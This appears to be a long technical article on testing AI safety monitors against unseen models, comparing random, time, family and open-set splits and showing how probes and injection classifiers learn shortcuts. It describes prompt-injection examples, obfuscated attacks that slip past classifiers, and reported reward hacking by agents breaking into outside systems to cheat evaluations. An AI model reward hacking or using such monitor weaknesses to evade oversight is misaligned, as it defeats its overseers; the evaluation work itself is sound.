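# Testing AI safety monitors on models they have not seen: time splits, family holdouts and open-set tests

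## What a monitor's test score says about later models

A safety monitor is a system that reads an AI model's inputs, outputs, reasoning or internal activity and flags suspected misconduct or failure. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) lists mistakes, unauthorised actions and unapproved strategies among the things an overseer hopes to catch with a monitor. An alarm may block a reply, halt an agent (a model that acts through tools such as a browser or a command line) or send the case to a person. *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) describes monitors as the main oversight of the agents that AI developers run internally.

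Developers can train and test a monitor only on models that already exist, but it stays in use as new models arrive. For example, Nakajima and Mizuno (2026), in *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, point out that trust in tools for detecting machine-written manuscripts rests on benchmarks with a fixed set of models, while authors keep switching to newer ones. How well a test score predicts a monitor's performance on newer models depends largely on how the testers divided their data.

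A model version is one fixed release, such as GPT-5.1. A model family is a group of versions that share a developer, a base model (the network before its developer tunes it for conversation or other uses) or a training lineage. Versions in one family tend to resemble each other, so a monitor that works on five of them has not passed five independent tests.

### Five kinds of monitor

A detector is any classifier that separates two kinds of text or behaviour, and a monitor is a detector that someone uses for safety.

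Text detectors estimate whether a language model wrote a passage. In 2026 the AI conference NeurIPS ran every submission to one of its tracks through Pangram, a commercial detector, and rejected 178 of them (18.4% of the track) without review, according to Nakajima and Mizuno. Text detectors are used to check authorship more than safety, but they are the simplest example of the problem of later models, because a writer can switch to a new model that the detector has no examples of.

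A prompt-attack classifier looks for attempts to hijack a model through the text it reads. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two such attacks. In a jailbreak, the user writes a malicious prompt to get round the model's safety mechanisms. In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in outside data that the model later retrieves. For example, a user asks an assistant to summarise unread email, and one message contains an order to forward private correspondence to the attacker. Meta's Prompt Guard 2, a small classifier with 86 million parameters, can check the messages before they reach the assistant. *RAISED* (2026), a paper on defending agents, describes a setup in which Prompt Guard 2 scores each new tool response separately, and the software replaces any response with a safety score below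 0.5 with a notice that it has omitted the data.

Guard models are language models trained to label conversations safe or unsafe. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2025) describes one, Qwen3Guard, which reads a user's request or a model's answer and assigns a category such as violence or self-harm. It also has a label between safe and unsafe, "controversial", for content on which reasonable policies differ. Its training data include matched pairs, such as a request for how to make a bomb and one for how to make a cake, to discourage it from treating the word "make" as a sign of danger.

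An activation probe is a small classifier that takes a language model's activations as input instead of text. Activations are the long lists of numbers the model computes as it processes each token (a word or piece of a word). Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, builds a linear probe by picking a layer of the network, recording the activation vector *x* for each labelled prompt, and fitting a linear classifier. The score is *w* · *x* + *b*, where *w* holds one learned weight for each number in *x* and *b* is a constant. Such a probe might learn to separate a question about killing a Python process, a routine computing task, from a question about killing a person. Probes need little extra computation because the monitored model computes the activations anyway, as Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) explain in *Building Production-Ready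 Probes For Gemini*. Their probes are designed to detect requests for help with cyberattacks.

The last kind of monitor is an ordinary language model that judges a transcript by following written instructions. For example, a company might have a second model read a coding agent's log and flag any case where the agent deleted a failing test instead of fixing the fault. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that it is now common to have a language model review an agent's actions, its chain of thought (the text in which a model reasons before it acts) or both. A monitor as capable as the model it reads could double the running cost. One remedy that Kramár and colleagues study is to run a probe on everything and pass only the uncertain cases to the language model.

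### From scores to error rates

Most monitors produce a score and raise an alarm when it exceeds a threshold. Building and testing a monitor takes three separate sets of labelled data: training data to fit its parameters, calibration data (which many papers call validation data) to set the threshold, and test data to measure how well it performs. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) set their probe's threshold so that it flags at most 5% of the harmless agent logs in their validation set. Nakajima and Mizuno set theirs so that a detector flags 1% of a pool of human-written abstracts that it never saw in training.

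When a monitor is a prompted language model, its builder reads its mistakes and rewrites the instructions, so the cases behind each rewrite are effectively training data. AISI revised a monitor that detects cheating several times to reduce false alarms, then estimated how much cheating it missed using examples that staff had identified by hand. Those examples can only represent cheating that people already know how to recognise.

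Suppose a test set contains 100 real cases of misconduct and 1,000 harmless cases, and a monitor sorts them as follows (the counts are invented):

| | Real misconduct | Harmless |
|---|---:|---:|
| Flagged | 80 | 20 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 980 |
| Total | 100 | 1,000 |

Recall, also called the true positive rate, is the share of real cases that the monitor flags, here 80/100 = 80%. The false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that the monitor flags, here 20/1,000 = 2%. Lowering the threshold can only raise each rate or leave it unchanged, so a recall figure means little without the false positive rate at the same threshold.

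AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not depend on a choice of threshold. It is the probability that a random real case scores higher than a random harmless one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The example has 100 × 1,000 = 100,000 such pairs, and the order of most of them can be worked out from the table. The 80 flagged real cases all score higher than the 980 unflagged harmless ones, which gives 78,400 pairs in the right order. The 20 missed real cases all score lower than the 20 false alarms, which gives 400 pairs in the wrong order. The order of the other 21,200 pairs depends on scores that the table does not record. With the same counts at this threshold, the AUROC could therefore be anywhere from 0.784, a mediocre ranking, to 0.996, a nearly perfect one.

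A monitor can also stop catching real cases while its AUROC stays the same, and this matters more for later models. Suppose the threshold is 0.6, real cases score about 0.8 and harmless ones score about 0.3. If every score drops by 0.3 on a new model, the order of the cases does not change, so neither does the AUROC. But real cases now score about 0.5, below the threshold, and the monitor flags nothing.

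Papers on guard models often report F1 instead, the harmonic mean of recall and precision. Precision is the share of alarms that are real, which is 80 out of 100 in the table. It falls as misconduct becomes rarer, even when the monitor stays the same.

### The assumption behind a random split

The usual way to get training and test data is to collect everything, shuffle it and cut. A random split of this kind ignores which model, source or date each example comes from. Write *s*(*x*) for the monitor's score on case *x*, τ for the threshold, and *P*<sub>old</sub> for the distribution that produced the collected cases. Recall on the test set then estimates

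*R*<sub>old</sub> = Pr( *s*(*x*) > τ | *x* is real misconduct from *P*<sub>old</sub> ).

Anyone who will run the monitor next year wants to know *R*<sub>new</sub>, the same probability for cases drawn from *P*<sub>new</sub>. Using the probability for past cases in its place assumes that future cases come from the same distribution as past ones (*P*<sub>new</sub> = *P*<sub>old</sub>).

More data of the same sort will not test that assumption. If the measured recall *R*<sub>old</sub> is 80%, its standard error is 4 percentage points with 100 independent real cases and 0.4 with 10,000. But if *R*<sub>new</sub> is thirty points lower, neither test will show the drop. The cases also usually aren't independent, because a shuffle puts outputs of the same model in both the training and test sets, which tends to raise the score further.

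Keeping duplicates out of the test set is necessary, but it is a much weaker safeguard than it looks. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026), a paper about restoring safe behaviour in modified models, randomly splits each benchmark's prompts roughly 60:40, fits on the larger part and scores on the smaller. Although no prompt appears in both parts, the paper describes its headline results as generalisation within the suite, not transfer to a different distribution of prompts.

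Kramár and colleagues use a stricter test. They include very long inputs, known jailbreaks and automated attacks only in their test data, and they draw their validation data from a different distribution than their test data so that the threshold is not tuned to the test conditions. All of these shifts are in what users send. The main experiments monitor only Gemini 2.5 Flash, so they don't show how well the same probe would work on a successor.

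If the monitored model does not change and its users stay similar, the assumption that test data and future data come from the same distribution may be close enough to true, and a random split is then a sensible use of scarce data. The assumption is less likely to hold after a new model is released.

### What a new release can change

The most visible change between versions is in wording, which Nakajima and Mizuno measure by comparing word frequencies in each version's output. Text detectors depend directly on such habits, and guard models that judge answers may depend on them too. The model-written answers in Qwen3Guard's training data came from releases available in 2025, including DeepSeek-R1 and models from the Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 series, so Qwen3Guard could not have learned from them any style peculiar to a 2026 model.

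The kinds of misconduct also change. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) describes reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in a task's scoring to get a high score without doing the task, as a growing problem in agents. Its extreme case is from July 2026, when hundreds of OpenAI agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face while looking for a way to cheat on an evaluation. In one of AISI's own tests, which a configuration error had made impossible to solve, AISI reports that the model wrote code and ran it on an outside service to try to reach the evaluation's infrastructure. A monitor whose examples of cheating all come from edited unit tests has no examples similar to either incident.

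The right labels for a fixed list of prompts may change from one model version to the next. *Train Once, Transfer Where?* (Alpman and Altun, 2026) separates labels that depend only on the input, such as whether a prompt contains an injection, from labels that depend on how the model responds, such as whether it gives up its answer to agree with the user (sycophancy). The same prompt can produce sycophancy in one version and not in the next, so labels of the second kind cannot be reused for a new version without checking.

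Later models also do different tasks. Agents now carry out long, multi-step tasks with growing autonomy, as AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) notes, so a log may be far longer than anything in the monitor's training data and may involve tools that did not exist when the builders collected that data. Some of the log may consist of messages between agents, which AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* counts as a separate surface for oversight, alongside activations, chains of thought and external actions. These changes also affect prompt-attack classifiers, which never read the model's output, because an assistant with more tools takes in more kinds of outside text and attackers write new attacks for it.

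How much of a model's reasoning a monitor can read depends on the vendor and the model version. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of vendors' documentation, records that OpenAI's public interface supplies summaries of the reasoning but withholds the raw text, and that several Anthropic models omit it by default. An outside company's monitor that relies on full reasoning may lose part of its input when the company switches models. Even with full access, the reasoning text may become less informative. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* reports that researchers worry that changes in training procedure, data and scale could easily make reasoning less useful for monitoring. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) discusses pretraining, architecture, reinforcement learning and model-generated data as possible causes. If a model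 reasoned entirely in its internal state, a monitor that reads transcripts would see only the model's actions, though the experts whom AISI interviewed disagree about whether such designs will become dominant.

An activation probe takes a model's internal activations as input, so changing the model changes what the probe receives. Sometimes the old probe cannot run on the new model. Alpman and Altun, for example, use Qwen3-4B, whose activation vectors have 2,560 numbers, and Gemma-4-12B, whose vectors have 3,840, so a probe's weights for one do not fit the other. Where the sizes match, reuse still depends on what Tsatsos calls the preserved-representation assumption: the successor must represent harmfulness similarly enough to its base model for the old boundary to separate the cases. Further training can rotate the direction from harmless prompts to harmful ones. If that direction turned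 by an angle θ away from the probe's direction and nothing else changed, the probe would keep cos θ of the separation between the two groups, or about 0.87 of it at 30°.

The normal remedy is to retrain the probe on the new model's activations, which takes few resources if the original labelled texts are still available. Alpman and Altun note that an organisation may have deleted these texts, privacy rules may bar their transfer, or an outside vendor may own them. Anyone testing a probe on later models should therefore state whether they reused the old weights or only the method for fitting new ones, since success with a refitted probe is no evidence that the old weights would have worked.

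### Three stricter ways to divide the data

A time split trains and calibrates a monitor only on material from before a chosen date and tests it only on material from after that date. *Frontier models need only one text* (2026), a study of text detectors, uses only the testing half of this method. Its test set is 1,000 American news articles from 10 and 11 November 2026, after the release of every detector in the comparison. The dates guarantee that no detector trained on those articles, but not that any of the articles were written by a model new to the detectors.

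Leave-one-family-out testing trains a monitor on all model families but one, tests it on the family left out, and repeats this for each family. Alpman and Altun apply the principle to probes for four families, Qwen, Gemma, Llama and OLMo. They build a probe for a model in one family from probes for models in the others.

An open-set test contains kinds of failure or attack that were absent from training. *BabelSafe* (2026), a multilingual safety benchmark with its own guard model, withheld a random 10% of the safety rules and all their training examples, then tested the guard model on those rules.

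These protocols measure different things. A time split estimates how a monitor would have done if someone had installed it on a given day, and the later models it is tested on may be close relatives of the earlier ones. A family holdout tests the monitor on an unrelated developer's model, which may be older than the models in the training set. An open-set test measures how well the monitor detects unfamiliar misconduct, possibly from a model that is well represented in its training data. A monitor for cheating in code could work on next month's version from the same developer, fail on a rival's model of the same age, and miss the first agent that attacks the grading server instead of the tests.

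## Why random splits inflate scores, and what to hold out instead

Training data for monitors usually contain groups of similar examples. Researchers paraphrase one prompt twenty times, fill a template from a list, or download a dataset that one team built in one format. A random split divides each group between the training and test sets, so the test set is full of examples that closely resemble those the monitor learned from.

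Suppose a template produced *m* prompts and a random split puts a share *f* of all the data into training. The chance that the training set contains at least one other prompt from the same template as a given test prompt is about 1 − (1 − *f*)<sup>*m*−1</sup>. With five prompts per template and an 80:20 split, that is 1 − 0.2<sup>4</sup>, or 99.8%. Deleting exact duplicates doesn't remove these related prompts, because they differ by a few words.

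### How origin gives away the label

Shared origin inflates the score when it also predicts the label, because a monitor can then learn a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the collected data but has no lasting connection with the behaviour the monitor is meant to catch. *SEA-Guard* (2026), a paper on a guard model for Southeast Asian languages, cites earlier work which found that synthetic safety datasets often phrase safe examples as questions and harmful ones as commands. A classifier can do well on such data by learning to tell questions from commands. To weaken the shortcut, the SEA-Guard team deleted training examples that a bag-of-words classifier, which ignores word order, could label with confidence. This reduced the data from 1 million to 870,000 samples per language.

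In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) show that a probe can do well on a random split and then fail badly on a new dataset. They trained each probe on one dataset of harmful requests and one of harmless ones, holding out a random 20% for testing. Accuracy on this test was above 98% for every probe. But a probe for Qwen2.5-7B that scored 99.4% caught only 1.5% of the harmful requests in AdvBench, a dataset not used in its training. Simple classifiers based on counts of words and short phrases also mostly scored above 95% on the random split, so a high score on it did not require much understanding of harm.

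Wang and colleagues then had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of the test requests while keeping the sentence form, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes flagged between 63% and 92% of these harmless requests. When GPT-4o rephrased the harmless requests to remove that form, the probes labelled 83% to 100% of them correctly. More varied harmless examples in training might have prevented this shortcut, but the results on the random split didn't show that they were needed.

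### Leaving out a whole dataset

The largest clump of related examples is an entire dataset. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) measured how much better a probe detects malicious prompts when it has trained on other prompts from the same dataset. The benchmark combines 18 datasets with about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. It includes harmful requests, jailbreaks, injections hidden in emails and tool outputs, and attempts to extract a password, as well as ordinary instructions and office emails.

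Fomin fitted linear probes to the activations of four models and tested the probes in two ways. Five-fold cross-validation repeats a random split five times, each time training the probe on four fifths of the shuffled prompts and testing it on the remaining fifth. Leave-one-dataset-out testing trains the probe on every dataset but one and tests it on the one left out. Two datasets shared a system prompt, so Fomin merged them and ran 17 rounds.

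| Model | AUROC in cross-validation | AUROC with a whole dataset held out |
|---|---:|---:|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |

Fomin reports AUROC gaps of 0.080 to 0.165, though the rounded scores for the smallest model differ by 0.169. For Llama-3.1-8B, the share of pairs in which a harmless prompt outranks a malicious one rises from 4 in 1,000 to 88 in 1,000. Six of the datasets have official test sets, but testing on these didn't reveal the problem. The AUROC was 0.997 because the test prompts came from the same sources as the training data.

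Eleven of the 17 datasets contain only malicious or only harmless prompts. Based on the sizes and proportions that Fomin lists, always guessing the more common label in a prompt's dataset would be right about 90% of the time. A prompt's dataset is also easy to identify. Fomin trained a second classifier to do this, and it was right 96.6% of the time using the model's internal features and 89.1% using raw activations, compared with 5.6% for chance.

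On five datasets with a real mixture of labels, accuracy was still 12.5 points lower when the dataset was absent from training, so single-label datasets don't explain the whole gap. Pooling scores from 17 separately trained probes, whose scales may differ, doesn't fully explain it either. A single probe ranks all the prompts within each mixed dataset, and the held-out AUROC across these datasets still ranged from 0.655 to 0.994.

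The range of scores across held-out datasets matters more to a user than the average, which does little to predict how the monitor will do on the next source. Without training on InjecAgent, a dataset of instructions planted in tool responses, Fomin's probe for Llama-3.1-8B caught 98.9% of its attacks, while the probe for Qwen-3.5-2B caught none. *Latent Undertow* (2026) repeated the protocol with 29 datasets and found a best mean AUROC of 0.918, compared with 0.998 on familiar data. The standard deviation of accuracy was 25 to 30 points across held-out datasets, compared with about 1 point across random folds.

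Random splits can also favour a probe that transfers worse to new data. *Geometry-Lite* (2026) compared safety probes on nine models, leaving out one of seven benchmarks at a time. One probe used the difference between the average harmful and average harmless activations across several layers. On familiar data, which is what a random split tests, it did worse than the best single-layer probe for every model. On the held-out benchmarks, it did better in 46 of 63 comparisons, with a pooled AUROC of 0.889 against 0.842.

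### Looking for the shortcuts and trying to remove them

To find the features responsible, Fomin used a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites activations as a long list of features, most of them zero for any given prompt. Each feature is supposed to correspond to one concept. Let *w*<sub>*j*</sub> be the weight of feature *j* in a probe trained on all the datasets, and *w*<sub>*j*</sub><sup>(−*i*)</sup> its weight when dataset *i* is missing. The feature's retention is

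*r*<sub>*j*</sub> = min<sub>*i*</sub> ( *w*<sub>*j*</sub><sup>(−*i*)</sup> / *w*<sub>*j*</sub> ).

A feature might have a weight of 2.0 with all the data and about 1.9 when most of the datasets are left out one at a time, but only 0.06 when one particular dataset is left out. Its retention is then 0.06/2.0, or 0.03, and almost all of its apparent value came from that dataset. Fomin counts features with a retention of at most 0.5 as shortcuts. Among the 50 most heavily weighted features, 28% were shortcuts for Llama-3.1-8B and 44% for Gemma-3-27B. The cut-off is somewhat arbitrary, and moving it to 0.3 or 0.7 changes the Llama figure to 14% or 56%.

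Deleting the shortcut features changed the held-out AUROC by only 0.1 points, apparently because other features carried the same information. Fomin therefore doesn't claim that the shortcut features cause the gap. Retention helps spot suspicious features, but a high retention score doesn't guarantee that a monitor will transfer.

Seven standard remedies also failed to close the gap. They included training the probe against a second network that predicts the dataset, giving small datasets more weight, and balancing the two labels. Held-out performance changed by between −1.75 and +0.7 points, and the largest drop came from removing the 16 directions in activation space that best identified the dataset. Removing 16 random directions lowered performance by only 0.02 points, so the directions that identify a dataset apparently also carry some of the information about attacks, which makes the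 dataset information hard to remove on its own.

Shortcuts may not explain the whole gap. A new dataset may contain harder attacks, different topics or different labelling rules, so even a monitor that doesn't rely on shortcuts could do worse on it.

A score on a held-out dataset can still be too high if a related dataset remains in training. AdvBench and HarmBench both contain direct harmful requests, and Fomin's probe classified 71.1% of them correctly when only one of the two was missing from training. With both missing, that fell to 44.6%. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026) withheld whole groups of datasets. Detectors trained only on datasets about compliance with rules had a mean AUROC of 0.552 on safety benchmarks. Those trained only on safety datasets had a mean of 0.476 on rule-compliance benchmarks, which is worse than chance, even though detectors trained and tested within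 the same domain reached 0.78 to 0.98.

### Withholding types of attack

A new dataset differs from the old ones in many ways at once. Akhi (2026), in *Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3*, came closer to isolating one of them, the type of attack. Akhi's dataset has 5,441 synthetic prompts in 16 categories. Most consist of a task, such as summarising, and a short document, with an extra instruction inside the document or after it. Harmful and harmless instructions appear in both places, so an instruction's position alone is a very weak clue to whether it is harmful.

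Akhi fine-tuned DeBERTa-v3-base, a small text model, to separate attacks from harmless prompts. The model's accuracy was 100% in all three runs on a random tenth of the training pool, but 70.1% of these test prompts shared their first 50 characters with a training prompt. Accuracy fell to 75.5% on a test set with three attack types that the training data lacked: obfuscated instructions (for example, text in base64 or written backwards), instructions split between two variables, and attacks in other languages. Labeling every prompt in that set malicious would have scored 66.0%.

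The harder test also used new documents and new wordings, so attack type may not explain the whole gap between the two scores. But the missed attacks clearly point to attack type as a cause. When Akhi repeated the runs, the classifier caught every attack of a familiar type and only 18.2% of the obfuscated ones. More training data of the same kind made no difference, as accuracy was already 76.2% with a quarter of the training set.

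Akhi added 24 of the missing attacks (obfuscated and split instructions) to the training set, then tested on the remaining attacks of those two types and the harmless prompts. Accuracy rose from 66.7% to 96.5%. The gain held on attacks built from templates that did not appear among the 24.

After the addition, the classifier correctly passed only 9.3% of harmless prompts in unfamiliar encodings such as binary, down from 92.0% before. It had seen encoded text only in attacks, and it now flagged nearly everything encoded. Testing on new attacks without similar harmless prompts would have made the addition look like a success.

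One published classifier, ProtectAI v2, scored 93.6% on Akhi's harder test without training on Akhi's data, probably because its own training data covered those attacks. It caught all 300 obfuscated prompts, but it also flagged 88% of the harmless encoded ones. On a public set of human-written injections it caught 36.7%, while a classifier trained on another part of that dataset caught 98.3%. Whether an attack type is unseen depends on the monitor's training data, so a benchmark cannot be an open-set test for every monitor.

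False alarms also depend on where the prompts come from. *PIDS-Bench* (Shire and Kim, 2026) kept prompts derived from the same seed on the same side of its split. A detector with an F1 above 0.98 on the held-out portion still flagged about a third of harmless, security-related prompts from public collections. Adding harmless prompts that resemble attacks to the training data nearly eliminated false alarms on prompts constructed in the same way, but most of the false alarms on the public prompts remained. The harmless prompts in a test set therefore need to come from new sources as much as the attacks do.

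### Detecting the attack instead of the action

Some shortcuts are present in all the data, so no split will expose them. In *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough*, Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) studied an agent that operates websites from screenshots. Their probe separated clean screens from screens with a malicious banner with an AUROC of 0.998, even though they had kept all the steps of each task on one side of the split. But when they filled the same banner with gibberish, the probe could not tell it from the malicious one (AUROC 0.489). The original test therefore could not show whether the probe detected malicious text or just the presence of a banner. The probe did rank the malicious banner above a harmless instruction in 18 of 20 pairs, so it may have picked up some of the meaning, but 20 test tasks and one model are too few to establish how much.

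For a monitor of agents, a more serious mistake is confusing an attack on the agent with the agent's response to it. Sinha (2026), in *Exposure Is Not Commitment*, gave an agent based on Qwen2.5-7B office tasks, such as finding an appointment in a calendar. In 240 of the 280 cases, the material it read contained an injected instruction, for example to delete a file. The other 40 cases had no injection. Of those 240 cases, the agent chose the unsafe action in 141 and ignored the injection in 99.

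Sinha first trained a probe the usual way, to separate unsafe cases from all others. The probe ranked every attacked-but-safe case above every clean one, an AUROC of 1.000 for detecting exposure to an attack. Its AUROC was only 0.672 for predicting, before the agent acted, which attacked cases would end in the unsafe action. At the default threshold, it raised an early alarm in all 141 unsafe cases and in all 99 cases where the agent ignored the attack.

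An overall AUROC can hide this. Comparing unsafe cases with the rest combines two comparisons, weighted by the number of cases:

AUROC = (99 × *A*<sub>attacked</sub> + 40 × *A*<sub>clean</sub>) / 139,

where *A*<sub>attacked</sub> compares unsafe cases with attacked-but-safe ones, and *A*<sub>clean</sub> compares them with clean ones. Take a monitor that detects every injection but has no idea what the agent will do, so that *A*<sub>clean</sub> = 1 and *A*<sub>attacked</sub> = 0.5. Its overall AUROC is 0.64. With 400 clean cases in place of 40, it would be 0.90, and the monitor would be no better at predicting unsafe actions.

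Sinha then trained on the attacked cases alone. The same simple type of probe improved from 0.672 to 0.763, and a logistic probe reached 0.853. The logistic probe fell to 0.795 when Sinha kept all cases with the same user task on the same side of the split, so the random split had somewhat inflated the score even in this better-posed test. A text classifier based on word frequencies scored 0.855 on the random split and 0.780 on the grouped one, so the probe's access to the model's internals gave it no clear advantage in predicting the action.

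A probe trained the usual way learns different things depending on the model and the mix of cases. With Mistral-7B, where the agent had ignored an attack in most of the cases labelled safe, the probe predicted unsafe actions fairly well (0.835) but tended to score clean cases above attacked-but-safe ones. With OLMo-2-7B, it detected both exposure to an attack and the coming action. A prompted language model can have the same weakness as the first probe. When Sinha prompted Qwen itself to judge the cases, it detected attacks almost perfectly but predicted its own compliance with an AUROC of only 0.615. All these results come from one benchmark, with attackers who did not adapt to the monitor, but they are still a good reason to report attacked-but-safe cases separately.

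Another defence is to build the data in matched pairs, as in Qwen3Guard's training data. For *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, Wu and Wei (2026) had Claude write pairs of requests that differ in as few words as possible, such as one about printing passable "twenty pound notes" and one about printing passable "stage money". They also group the examples in each dataset and keep each group on one side of the split. True and false statements are grouped by relation, so if statements about birthplaces are in the test set, none are in training. Some leaks remained. On statements about people's given names, a classifier given one statement at a time reached an AUROC of 0.85 from spelling.

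### Matching the held-out unit to the claim

What to hold out depends on what someone wants to claim about the monitor. A detector of hijacked agents could score well by recognising tasks, so *DriftNet* (2026) uses a split in which training and test transcripts share no task template. *The Model's Tell* (2026), which deals with attacks that make a model reveal confidential text, tests separately on new confidential content, new attack templates and both together. The combined test is important because a monitor may handle either change alone but fail when both occur, as they often will after release. A monitor for reward hacking likewise needs test transcripts from a source absent from its training data.

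If a monitor is built on a pretrained model, withholding test data from the monitor's own training may not be enough. *Gate AI* (2026), an evaluation of security products, notes that the pretraining data of modern detectors of this kind almost certainly includes public prompt-injection datasets. Testing on attacks created after the base model's training cutoff avoids this problem.

In the table below, "hold out" means to keep material out of training and calibration, and away from anyone revising a monitor's instructions.

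| Claim about the monitor | What to hold out | A leak that is easy to miss |
|---|---|---|
| It works on new prompts of a familiar kind | Every prompt that shares a seed, template or task with a test prompt | Paraphrases and encoded copies that a search for exact duplicates misses |
| It works on a new source | The whole dataset and any closely related ones | A second dataset built from the same prompts or by the same method |
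| It catches a new type of attack | Every example of that type | The same attack under another name, or in the data of a ready-made detector |
| It works on the next model version | All outputs and activations from that version | A threshold chosen after looking at the new version's scores |
| It works on a new developer's model | Every version in that model family | Another company's model fine-tuned from the same base |
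| It would have worked after a given date | Everything created after that date, including labels and revised instructions | Later material in the pretraining data of the monitor's base model |

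## Splitting by time and measuring decay

To run a time split, the tester dates every example, chooses a cut-off, and freezes the monitor and threshold built from the earlier examples. The tester then measures recall and the false positive rate in each later period. Because a single cut-off may fall just before an unusually easy or difficult model, the tester moves the cut-off forward and repeats the procedure.

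An example can have several dates. A transcript generated this week may come from a model released two years ago, and a jailbreak that appeared on a forum in spring may not reach a company's logs until winter. The relevant date is the release of the model version that produced the transcript for a claim about later models, and the attack's first appearance for a claim about later attacks. Labels also have dates. If reviewers learned to recognise a kind of cheating in December, a monitor installed the previous June could not have trained on labels that reflect that knowledge.

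### Three rules from malware detection

Developers of malware classifiers faced this problem earlier, since they train on known malicious programs while attackers keep writing new ones. Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018), in *TESSERACT*, collected 129,728 Android apps from 2014 to 2016, about 10% of them malicious. They trained published classifiers on the apps from 2014, tested them on the next two years, and set out three rules for such tests, the first of which other researchers had already proposed:

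- Every training example must be older than every test example.
- Within each test period, the malicious and harmless examples must come from the same stretch of time.
- The share of malicious examples in the test must be close to the share in real use.

They then violated these rules to measure the effect on F1. One of their classifiers, DREBIN, uses features such as the permissions an app requests. Another, MaMaDroid, uses patterns in an app's calls to Android's built-in functions.

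| How the data were divided | F1 of DREBIN | F1 of MaMaDroid |
|---|---:|---:|
| Ten-fold cross-validation, ignoring dates | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Testing on apps from the past | 0.76 | 0.49 |
| Harmless and malicious apps from different periods | 0.77 | 0.65 |
| Dates respected, but 90% malware in training and test | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| All three rules kept | 0.58 | 0.32 |

Cross-validation inflates the score because malware comes in groups of closely related programs, and a random split puts programs from the same group in both the training and test sets. In real use, new groups appear that were absent from the training data.

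Breaking the second rule gives the classifier a shortcut. If the malicious apps are older than the harmless ones, it can separate them by looking for Android functions that didn't exist when the attackers wrote their apps. Someone building a safety monitor could easily make the same mistake by collecting misconduct from 2024 models and harmless logs from current ones. The monitor could then do well just by recognising which model wrote the text.

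The effect of the third rule is partly arithmetic. In a test with 90% malware, a program that flags every app has a precision of 0.90 and a recall of 1, so its F1 is 2 × 0.90 × 1 / 1.90, or 0.947. The scores of 0.94 and 0.96 in the table are about what that program would get. MaMaDroid's published F1 of up to 0.99 came from cross-validation on a dataset with 86% malware.

For most safety monitors, a test with a realistic share of misconduct would contain very few cases of it. Recall and the false positive rate don't depend on that share, so a tester can include more misconduct than is realistic, measure these two rates, and then calculate precision for a realistic share. An F1 score taken directly from such a test would be misleading.

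Breaking a rule doesn't always raise the score. The extended version of *TESSERACT* (Kan, McFadden and colleagues, 2024) repeated the comparison on 259,230 apps covering five years. When the harmless and malicious apps came from different periods, DREBIN's F1 was 0.30, compared with 0.47 when all the rules were kept. A shortcut that works in the training period can lead to wrong predictions later.

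The rules also depend on reliable dates and labels. Pendlebury and colleagues checked the dates of 25,000 apps against when they first appeared on VirusTotal, a service that scans files with many antivirus programs. They also ended their dataset in 2016, partly because antivirus verdicts take about a year to settle. Labels for AI misconduct may be slow to settle too, and this would affect the newest models most. If reviewers don't yet recognise a new form of cheating, they will label those cases harmless. Any that the monitor fails to flag then won't be counted as misses, so its measured recall will be too high.

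### Choosing periods and averaging over them

Short periods show when a monitor fails, but each needs enough cases to give a stable estimate. Pendlebury and colleagues suggest at least 1,000 apps per period, which in their data meant one month. If 10% are malware, 1,000 apps include only about 100 malicious ones, so a recall near 50% has a standard error of 5 percentage points. For monitors of AI models, a model version is often a more useful unit than a month, because some months have no important release and others have several.

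To compare classifiers with a single number, Pendlebury and colleagues proposed the area under time (AUT). If *f*<sub>*k*</sub> is the score in period *k*, and there are *N* periods, then

AUT(*f*, *N*) = [1 / (*N* − 1)] × Σ<sub>*k* = 1 to *N* − 1</sub> ( *f*<sub>*k*</sub> + *f*<sub>*k*+1</sub> ) / 2.

The area under time (AUT) is calculated by averaging each adjacent pair of scores, then averaging those results. Suppose a monitor's recall in four periods is 0.95, 0.93, 0.27 and 0.94. The pair averages are 0.94, 0.60 and 0.605, so the AUT is 0.715. A monitor with a recall of 0.715 in every period would have the same AUT, even though the first monitor missed nearly three quarters of the misconduct in period 3. The lowest score therefore needs to be reported with the AUT, preferably alongside the whole series.

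The formula also gives the first and last periods half the weight of the others. If the drop to 0.27 came in period 4 instead of period 3, the AUT would be 0.827. A monitor that failed on the newest model would therefore score higher than one that failed earlier and recovered, even though the newest model is probably the one its users care most about.

Kan and colleagues found that an average can hide decay. DREBIN's AUT was 0.50 over four years, but 0.75 over the first three months and 0.14 over the last three. They therefore recommend calculating the AUT over shorter windows as well. The length of the test can also change which classifier appears better. DeepDrebin, a neural network that uses the same features as DREBIN, scored 0.64 to DREBIN's 0.61 over the first two years, but 0.49 to DREBIN's 0.50 over all four.

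A monitor's score can fall because its training data are old or because one test period is harder than others. Moving the cut-off forward helps separate the two. The table below continues the invented example, and each row shows a monitor trained on more recent data than the one above it.

| Training data end just before | Recall in period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 | Period 4 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
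| Period 1 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.27 | 0.94 |
| Period 2 | – | 0.95 | 0.29 | 0.95 |
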